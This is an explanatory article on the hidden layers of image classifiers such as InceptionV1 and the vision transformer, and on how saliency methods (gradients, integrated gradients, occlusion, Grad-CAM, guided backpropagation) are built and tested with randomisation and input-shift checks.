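# Hidden layers in image-recognising neural networks, and why interpretability research turned to them

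## The layers of an image classifier and what their numbers mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital photograph and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes, such as "Labrador retriever" or "fire engine". The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using adjustable numbers called weights. Training on labelled photographs sets the weights. The operations are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the pixel values, the output layer holds the class probabilities, and every layer between them is a hidden layer.

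Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network arrives at its output. Much of the early work on image classifiers dealt with the input and output layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the clear meaning of the values in those layers. An input value is the amount of red, green or blue at a known place in the image, and an output value is the probability of a named class. The hidden layers compute the output from the input, but their values don't come labelled with a meaning.

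The main network studied in this research is InceptionV1, from Google. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet. The network won the classification part of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. Newer networks have long been more accurate, but InceptionV1 still matters because people have studied its insides so closely. The choice of network was not neutral, since Olah and colleagues picked it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why.

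### One photograph through InceptionV1

Take a photograph of a Labrador, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the input layer holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. (The network receives them after subtraction of a mean value, which shifts the scale and leaves the meaning alone.)

The first hidden layer is a convolution with 64 channels. Each channel is a detector with 147 weights, one for each of the three colour values at every pixel in a 7 × 7 window, and a constant called the bias. The network lays the window over one corner of the image, multiplies every value under it by the matching weight, and adds up the products and the bias. Then it moves the window two pixels along and repeats the sum with the same weights, until it has covered the image. Because a channel tests for the same pattern everywhere, it needs only 147 weights, compared with 150,528 for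 a neuron wired separately to every input value.

Suppose a channel has positive weights on the left half of its window and negative weights of the same size on the right half. The two halves cancel over a patch of even brightness. The sum is large and positive over an edge that is bright on the left, and large and negative over an edge that is bright on the right. The next operation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU(x) = max(0, x)), replaces every negative sum with zero, so the channel responds only to edges that are bright on the left. The result at one position is an activation, the number that a neuron produces for a given image.

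Because the window moves in steps of two pixels, the layer has 112 × 112 positions and 802,816 activations in all. Max pooling then reduces this number by keeping only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a channel, again moving in steps of two. This keeps the strongest responses but loses their exact place within the neighbourhood. Another convolution follows, with 192 channels. Its windows, like those of every later convolution, cover the outputs of earlier channels instead of colours.

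Nine Inception modules, the design that gave the network its name, follow a second round of pooling. Each module runs four branches on the same input: a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines the channels at a single position, a 3 × 3 convolution, a 5 × 5 convolution and a pooling branch. *Multi-Branch Networks (GoogLeNet)*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes how padding at the borders keeps all four outputs at the same height and width, so that the module can stack them along the channel axis. In the module that Szegedy and colleagues label 4d, and that interpretability researchers call mixed4d, the branches supply 112, 288, 64 and 64 channels, or 528 in total. A 1 × 1 convolution, which takes little computation, first reduces the number of channels entering the 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions. In mixed4d, the 3 × 3 convolution receives 144 channels, so each of its neurons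 sums over 144 channels at nine positions, using 1,296 weights.

The last module outputs a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, which discards all information about position. A final linear layer computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the 1,024 averages. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), so that every value is positive and the values sum to 1.

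| Stage | Height × width × channels | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| Second convolution, after pooling | 56 × 56 × 192 | 602,112 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 × 480 | 376,320 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 × 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 × 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Average pooling | 1 × 1 × 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Class probabilities | 1,000 classes | 1,000 |

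### A hidden layer as a block of numbers

Each hidden layer in the table, up to the averaging step, is a three-dimensional block. Two axes are position, across and down the image, and the third is the channel. Olah and colleagues call this block a cube of activations and describe several ways of slicing it, which recur throughout later research.

The smallest piece of mixed4d is a neuron, which is one channel at one position. The layer has 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 neurons. The 528 activations at a single position form a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the layer has detected around there, and the layer has 196 such vectors. Each channel is a detector, and its activations at all 196 positions form a 14 × 14 map of where in the photograph it responds.

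These divisions matter because explanations usually add up a layer's numbers by position or by channel, and each sum loses the information the other would show. In the Labrador photograph, an explanation by position might show that the area around the dog's head contributed most to the classification, but not whether the ears or the fur were responsible. An explanation by channel might show that a floppy-ear detector contributed, but not where it responded. Looking at single neurons preserves both kinds of information, but nobody can read through a hundred thousand of them for one photograph. Olah and colleagues thought that even the hundreds of channels could overwhelm a user.

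The axes also differ in where their meaning comes from. The designers fixed the meaning of position when they chose convolution, but training determines what each channel encodes. Even the numbering of the channels is arbitrary. Someone could shuffle the 528 channels of mixed4d, rearrange the next layer's weights to match, and get the same class probabilities for every photograph. Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to learn what channel 200 encodes.

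A cell in the 14 × 14 grid sits over a square of 16 × 16 pixels, but its vector can also depend on pixels outside that square. Each window covers outputs that were themselves computed from windows, so the region of the image that can affect a neuron widens with every layer. This region is 7 pixels across in the first convolution. Along the path with the largest windows, it reaches 235 pixels by mixed4b, which is more than the width of the photograph. A neuron near the middle of the grid in mixed4d can in principle depend on every pixel of the input.

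### Why two pixels already need a hidden layer

The class scores are weighted sums, but weighted sums of the pixels themselves would not be enough, as a small example shows. Suppose an image consists of two neighbouring pixels, a and b, each either 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the network must report an edge whenever they differ, whichever is brighter. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then edges, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are not.

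Without a hidden layer, the network can compute only a linear score, S = w₁a + w₂b + c, and report an edge when S exceeds some threshold t. The two edges then require

- w₁ + c > t and w₂ + c > t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 2t.

The two pairs without an edge require

- c ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ t, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 2t.

The same quantity would have to be both greater than 2t and no greater than 2t, so no weights can work. Reporting an edge when the score falls *below* the threshold does not help, because it only reverses the inequalities.

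This is the classic exclusive-or problem. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain that a network without hidden units fails because it tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, while this problem requires the same output for inputs with the least in common, such as all black and all white.

The next network adds a hidden layer of two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a), and outputs their sum.

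| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is right in all four cases. One hidden neuron detects an edge with the bright side on the left, and the other detects the reverse. The all-black and all-white images are as far apart as two images can be in pixel values, but both have h₁ and h₂ values of (0, 0), and a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ can now separate the edges from the rest. The hidden layer gives a new representation of the image in the sense that it discards overall brightness, which the task does not need, and makes the difference between the pixels explicit.

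The ReLU is essential because without it the output would be (a − b) + (b − a), which is zero for every input. More generally, a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum of the original inputs, so a stack of linear layers, however deep, can do no more than a single linear layer. Rumelhart and colleagues note that hidden units with linear responses bring no advantage.

Rumelhart and colleagues give a second solution, a network with a single hidden unit that switches on only when *both* inputs are 1. The output adds the two inputs and subtracts twice the hidden unit's value. In the notation used here, it is a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), which again gives 0, 1, 1, 0. The two networks give the same outputs on all four images, but the first has a pair of edge detectors and the second has a detector for "both white". The task and the correct answers therefore do not determine what a hidden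 neuron encodes.

### How training sets the hidden weights

A person wrote the two-pixel network's weights by hand, knowing what each hidden neuron should do. Nobody could do this for InceptionV1, which has about 6.8 million parameters by Szegedy and colleagues' counts. Such networks usually get their weights through back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented as a method for networks with hidden units "whose actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Training starts from small random weights. In a forward pass, the network computes its output for an example, and the training program measures the error against the correct output, which is the only target used in training. In a backward pass, the program calculates how the error would change with a slight change in each output, then in each neuron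 of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. For a hidden neuron j, this error signal is δⱼ = f′(xⱼ) · Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ, where f′(xⱼ) is the slope of the neuron's response at its current input xⱼ, and the sum multiplies the error signal δₖ of each neuron k that j feeds by the connecting weight wₖⱼ. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process over many examples.

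One training step on the two-pixel task shows the mechanism. The network starts with h₁ = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), h₂ = ReLU(−0.3a + 0.4b) and an output weight of 0.4 on h₁. For the edge a = 1, b = 0, h₁ is 0.5, h₂ is 0 and the output is 0.2, but the correct answer is 1. The error signal at the output is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and passing it back through the weight of 0.4 gives −0.32 at h₁. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from a to h₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.532 and the output weight from 0.4 to 0.44, which raises the output for this edge to about 0.23. The weight from b to h₁ doesn't change because b was 0, and the weights into h₂ don't change because its ReLU was off. The first neuron has become a slightly better detector of edges that are bright on the left, although the training specified only the correct output.

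Gradual steps of this kind may not reach the best possible weights. Rumelhart and colleagues found that training rarely ended in a solution much worse than the best, and that this happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. In an example very close to the two-pixel design, they trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In the trained network, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign on mirrored inputs, and the second unit had the weights of the first with the signs reversed. For a row of two inputs, that pattern is a − b and b − a, so training from random weights had produced the arrangement that a person would choose by hand.

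In their other example, hidden units take on meanings that appear in neither the input nor the output. The network had to complete statements about two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, such as who Colin's aunt is. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or age. After training on 100 of the 104 possible statements, the network also completed the remaining four correctly. When Rumelhart and colleagues examined the weights into six of the hidden units, they found that one unit mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. They could name these properties only afterwards, and they could check them against a structure they had designed themselves, which isn't possible with photographs.

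InceptionV1 was trained using errors from two intermediate classifiers as well as from its final output. Szegedy and colleagues worried that the error signal would not carry well through so many layers, so during training they attached two small extra classifiers to the middle of the network, at 4a and 4d. Each predicted the same 1,000 classes, and its errors counted with a weight of 0.3. The designers removed both after training. The extra error signals still concerned only class labels, and no one prescribed what any channel should detect. But the stated aim was to make the middle layers better at telling classes apart, and one of the classifiers was attached directly to mixed4d, a favourite layer for study. That layer may therefore look somewhat more orderly than it would in a network trained only from its final output.

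### The vision transformer

Convolution is one way to organise the hidden layers, but Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that an image classifier can work without it. Their vision transformer is an image version of the transformer, a design from language processing that handles text as a sequence of word-like pieces.

The network cuts the photograph into square patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16, in the same 14 × 14 arrangement as the positions of mixed4d. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, and a learned linear map turns these into a vector, also of 768 numbers in the ViT-Base version. The network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the image. At the start of training, these place vectors contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found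 that, after training, patches close together had similar place vectors.

The network adds a summary token (the "classification token" in the paper) to the 196 patch vectors. This extra vector doesn't come from any patch and starts out the same for every photograph. At the end of the network, the classifier uses only the summary token, so information from the patches can affect the classification only if it enters that token as it passes through the layers.

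Attention moves that information. From every vector z the network computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update patch i, it compares that patch's query with the keys of all the vectors, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

A = softmax(qkᵀ / √d), output = Av,

where d is the length of a query or key. A patch whose key matches the query well contributes a large share. ViT-Base runs 12 such operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, with d = 64, and merges their results. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then processes each vector separately.

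Neither operation replaces the vector it works on. In each layer the network computes

z′ = attention(z) + z, and then z = MLP(z′) + z′,

leaving out a rescaling step before each operation. Every patch therefore carries a running vector through the network, and each operation adds something to it. In ViT-Base, with 12 layers and two additions per layer, the final vector is the starting vector plus 24 contributions. InceptionV1 works differently: each of its modules computes a fresh set of channels from the previous set.

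The activations still form a block that one can divide by position or by channel, with the summary token as an extra position. The block holds 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers after every layer, whereas InceptionV1's shrinks with depth. Attention can combine information from opposite corners of the image in the first layer, while a convolutional network needs several layers to do so. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the attention heads reach. In the lowest layers, some heads already drew on most of the image, while others stayed local, much like early convolutions. The average reach grew with depth.

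Neurons are also harder to identify in ViT-Base. In InceptionV1, every channel of the block has passed through a ReLU, which gives it a threshold. The 768 entries of a running vector are sums of many contributions and have no such threshold. The nearest equivalent to InceptionV1's neurons are the 3,072 units in each layer's MLP, which use a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

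## Why explanations began with pixels and class labels

Olah and colleagues wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that the field's focus on input and output layers was "arguably" due to the clear meaning of those layers, but they did not count papers. A year earlier, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) had described a vast amount of existing work on the inside of networks, most of it on what particular neurons in vision networks compute. Both descriptions can be right. Researchers did study what neurons respond to in general, but when they wanted to explain why a network gave one photograph a particular label, they usually produced a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels or regions that contributed most to the class score.

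Class labels are a convenient place to start because each output neuron is trained to represent a named class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, point out that researchers who had trained a network without labels needed a separate set of annotated images to find the neuron for a given class. Hidden neurons always present this difficulty because they have no labels. A blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which does not help even an expert. The first hidden layer is a partial exception, since its weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, remarked that researchers commonly visualised features, but mostly only in that layer.

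Explanations also began with pixels and class labels for practical reasons. People who use a classifier usually want to know about one decision. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a specialist may want to see which part of the photograph led to the grade. A heat map points to places in an image that the specialist already knows how to read, so they don't need to learn what a channel is. Heat maps are also easy to make. Some methods only require submitting altered images and reading the resulting probabilities, so they work even on a network whose weights are secret. Others need the weights, but standard software can do the calculation without anyone knowing what the layers encode.

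### The gradient of a class score

Suppose that the score of a class were a weighted sum of the pixel values, S(I) = wᵀI + b, where I is the image written as one long list of numbers. The size of each weight would then show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of pixels, but Simonyan and colleagues approximate it by one in the neighbourhood of a particular photograph I₀. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

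S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

Each entry of w is the rate at which the class score would change if one colour value rose slightly. These rates are computed with the backward pass used in training, except that it starts from the class score instead of an error and continues past the first layer to the pixels. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, one backward pass gives 150,528 rates. Simonyan and colleagues then take the largest absolute value among the three colours at each pixel, which leaves one number per pixel to display as a heat map.

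"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether its saliency maps contain information about where objects are. The network had learned only from image labels, with no boxes or outlines. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, a colour segmentation spread from the most salient pixels to the rest. This method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with five guesses allowed per image. The winning entry, which did not rely on image labels alone, had an error of 29.9%. The maps therefore did contain information about location, but it was rough.

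However, a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, which can differ greatly from how much the input contributes to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a single-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same can happen in an image classifier when the evidence for a class is so strong that slightly more or less of it makes no difference.

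### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, typically a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each input by the total change in that input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

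In the single-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the input's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

This agreement holds in general. The attributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Users can use it to check the approximation a computer makes when it replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five steps, the example gives slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.4 and an attribution of 0.8. With 25 steps, it gives 0.96. Since the total should be 1, a user who sees a shortfall knows to take more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%.

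Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to InceptionV1 and to the retina classifier. On one retinal photograph, the attributions concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. The edges of the spots had positive values and the interiors had negative ones. The researchers took this to mean that the network relied on the boundaries.

They had derived the method from properties that any attribution should have, because they distrusted empirical tests. If someone alters the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and the class score barely moves, the method may be at fault, the network may behave oddly, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. They required that if an image and its baseline differ in only one input and produce different outputs, that input must receive some credit. They also required implementation invariance, which means that two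 networks with the same output for every possible input must have the same attributions.

Methods that meet these requirements can still disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all the way from the baseline to the input. An alternative from economics, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that choosing between these answers is somewhat subjective, but they claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness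 claims, although uniqueness does follow from several other sets of requirements. Such proofs show only that a method satisfies the chosen requirements, and leave open whether those requirements are the right ones for explaining a photograph.

### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus approached this more directly. They placed a grey square over one part of the image, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in different positions across the whole image. The resulting map shows how far the probability falls for each position. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

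The procedure requires no gradients or access to the weights. It is slow because the network must run once for each position of the square, and it also has two more fundamental weaknesses. A photograph with a grey square in it is an unusual input, so the probability may fall partly because the image is strange. Covering one region at a time also misses evidence that occurs twice. If a photograph contains two dogs and either would be enough for the label, covering each in turn may change almost nothing, and neither dog would then appear important on the map.

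Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how one channel of a hidden layer responded as the square moved. For a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. So even the strongest response in a hidden layer doesn't reliably show what decided the classification.

The two-pixel edge detector from the previous section shows how much these methods can differ. Its output, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), is 1 for a white pixel next to a black one, (1, 0). The table also includes another common method, gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient.

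| Method | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, absolute value | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 | 1 |
| Covering one pixel with black | 1 | 0 |
| Covering one pixel with grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The figures in the table are all calculated correctly. The edge is the difference between the two pixels, and each method divides the credit according to the value it uses as the alternative to the pixel's actual value. With a black baseline, a black pixel never receives credit, because its value does not change along the path. This would be a serious omission in a photograph of a black Labrador, where black pixels make up much of the dog.

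### Grad-CAM: a hidden layer shown as a picture

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, does use a hidden layer. They chose the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to relatively meaningful things, such as parts of objects, while its grid still preserves position. The calculation has two steps. For each channel k, one takes the gradient of the class score y with respect to the channel's activation at every position and averages these gradients over all Z positions:

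αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ,ᵢⱼ.

This gives each channel a weight for the class in question. At every position, one then adds up the channels' activations, multiplied by these weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ,ᵢⱼ).

The last step removes places that count against the class. Without it, Selvaraju and colleagues found, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well.

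In InceptionV1, the class score is a weighted sum of channel averages plus a bias, so the gradient at each of a channel's 49 positions is that channel's final-layer weight divided by 49. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the 49 cells of its map add up exactly to the class score minus the bias. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), used this fact but worked only for networks that compute class scores this way. Grad-CAM extends it to other convolutional networks, where the weights are an approximation.

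To display the result, researchers enlarge the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the photograph, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. Like any explanation based on position, the picture shows where the evidence for "Labrador retriever" is, but not which channels supplied it.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network whose final layers are fully connected, again by using the maps to draw a box around the object. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM's error was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. CAM was slightly better than Grad-CAM with five guesses, but it required a modified, retrained network that classified about three percentage points worse. These results show that the maps find objects, but not necessarily that they show what the network used. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a cabbage butterfly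 on a leaf, the leaf may have contributed to the classification. If it did, a map that correctly included the leaf would score worse on this task.

Guided backpropagation, another popular method, computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, which gives much cleaner pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues also noticed that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for the cat class looked almost the same as its map for the dog class. Maps this similar cannot explain much about why the network chose one class over another.

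### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this kind of suspicion in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They noted that an edge detector, which uses no classifier and no training data, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps. People who see the outline of a bird are likely to accept it as the reason for the label "bird". Their test assumed that if a map depends on what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

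They used Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Starting from the top of the network, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, block by block, until no trained weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original by eye and with several similarity measures. In a separate experiment they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

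Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, even when the whole network was random. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The shape of a junco, a small bird, remained visible in their maps after many blocks had become random. The maps also stayed similar to the originals by two measures of image structure, and by rank correlation ignoring the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

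In another check, Adebayo and colleagues kept the network's design but shuffled the labels of the training images. The trained networks memorised the random labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had not learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits. Yet for a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit, and the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input showed its shape clearly.

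Methods that multiply the gradient by the input show the digit whatever the gradient is, because the black background of these images enters the network as zero and makes the product zero there. Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines in other maps using a network with one 3 × 3 convolution, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights applied to it in the windows where the ReLU is on. Across a uniform area the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it. Even a random filter will therefore trace the edges of the photograph. They only suggest that the same explanation holds for a deep stack of such layers.

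Several replies followed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) described the experiment in terms of cause and effect, with the choice of task affecting both the trained network and the images used for the comparison. If few pixels could matter to the task, as with a white digit on black, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps for that reason alone. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' result for signed maps, and suggests that integrated gradients appeared to fail partly because the signs were ignored.

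Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, made the most thorough criticism. They accept that a good explanation should depend on the network's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. One of the similarity measures, the structural similarity index, compares two maps A and B patch by patch and includes the factor

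(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned random dots would pass. Gradients in ReLU networks are themselves rather noisy, so the good performance of gradient maps may come partly from their noise.

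Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised. If the intact lower layers do not respond to lake or grass in an image, no layer above them can respond to it, so those pixels should stay unimportant. They showed this in VGG-16 by keeping the layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. In a ResNet, a network with connections that skip layers, randomising some layers left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should not change much either.

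When they replaced parts of the image with blurred versions and measured the effect on the output, the methods ranked very differently. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. LRP passes the class score back through the network, dividing it among the units in each layer.

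These criticisms limit what the randomisation checks can establish, but guided backpropagation still fails as an account of what a network has learned. The argument about intact lower layers does not apply once every layer is random, and the maps stayed the same even then. A method can produce useful pictures of where the objects are and still contain very little information about the trained weights. Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one, since noise passes too. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a retrospective on these methods, adds that in some cases the similarity measures registered a change when the pictures looked much the same, so the result of even a single check can depend on whether it is judged by the measures or by eye.

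### Shifting the input

A different test, from Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, keeps the network's behaviour the same and changes only the way the image is written down. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then constructed a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. If the shift is m, so that every image x becomes x + m, they only had to change the bias of each first-layer neuron from b to b − wᵀm. The neuron's sum is then

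wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b,

exactly as before. Everything above the first layer is also the same, and both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. The mean subtraction in InceptionV1 is a shift of the same general kind, so this is an ordinary step in preparing images.

Since nothing about the decision has changed, Kindermans and colleagues argue, the saliency map should not change. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed this test. Gradient × input failed, and the two-pixel network shows why. If white is now 0 and black is −1, the edge that was (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). The gradients are still 1 and −1, so multiplying by the input now gives 0 for the white pixel and 1 for the black one. All the credit has moved from one pixel to the other, with the same picture and the same output. (The biases don't even need adjusting here, because each hidden neuron's weights add up to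 zero.)

The result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline. The method failed when the baseline was all zeros, since zero meant black in one network and white in the other. It passed when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, but Kindermans and colleagues made the method fail with this baseline too by adding a checkerboard instead of a constant. They also calculated a shift from a hand-drawn cat, small enough to leave the digit visible. Most of the attribution methods then produced maps that showed a cat as the explanation for the digit. The exception was PatternAttribution, which uses the covariance of the data to adjust for such shifts. Kindermans had developed it with several of the same colleagues.

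Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalising the data in a way that undoes the shift would restore many of the maps, and that a person would notice the cat in an image, although a similar trick would be much harder to spot in audio or text. Integrated gradients also has a fairly direct fix, which is to shift the baseline together with the images. Then x − x′ stays the same and the path passes through equivalent points, so the attributions do not change. This works for both the checkerboard and the cat, but the user has to know what counts as "no evidence" in a particular network, and the method doesn't provide this. The test is therefore better evidence against careless baselines than against integrated gradients itself.

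| Method | Randomised weights | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes (pass) | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No change (fail) | Pass |
| Gradient × input | Signs change, outline remains | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Depends on the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes (pass) | Not tested |

Only the plain gradient passes both tests in this table, but it assigns no credit to evidence once the score has levelled off.

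### What even a correct pixel map leaves out

Olah and colleagues knew of this work on unreliability, but their two objections to saliency maps in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* would apply even if the attributions were right. One is that pixels may be the wrong units. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, its value changes with brightness and contrast, and a pixel is far removed from an idea such as "Labrador retriever".

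Brightening a picture can change its pixel attributions without changing the network's output. For a faint edge with values (0.6, 0.4), the two-pixel network outputs 0.2, and integrated gradients from a black baseline gives 0.6 to the brighter pixel and −0.4 to the other. If both pixels become brighter by 0.3, the values are (0.9, 0.7) and the attributions are 0.9 and −0.7. The output is still 0.2, and so is the activation of the hidden neuron that detects edges with the bright side on the left. An explanation in terms of that neuron would be shorter and would be the same for both pictures.

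Pixel attributions can also be identical for networks that work differently. The previous section described two solutions to the two-pixel task, one with a pair of edge detectors and one with a detector for "both white". Integrated gradients gives both networks the same attributions for the edge (1, 0), whether the baseline is black or white. Implementation invariance requires this whenever two networks give the same output for every possible input. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe which inputs matter, but it means that such a method cannot show how the network gets from the inputs to the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

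The other objection is that a traditional saliency map shows one class at a time and doesn't let the user look further into a particular spot. A bright patch on the dog's head for "Labrador retriever" might be just as bright for "beagle", in which case it would not explain the choice between them. This objection is less fundamental, since anyone can compute a map for each of the 1,000 classes, but it is difficult to show the result to a person. Olah and colleagues computed attributions to all the classes and compressed them into a single coloured map.

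Olah and colleagues proposed applying attribution to hidden layers, to estimate the importance of a floppy ear detected at a given position rather than the importance of a pixel's colour. CAM and related methods already do much of this calculation, but Olah and colleagues consider it a wasted opportunity to project the result back onto the photograph, where the channels are no longer visible.

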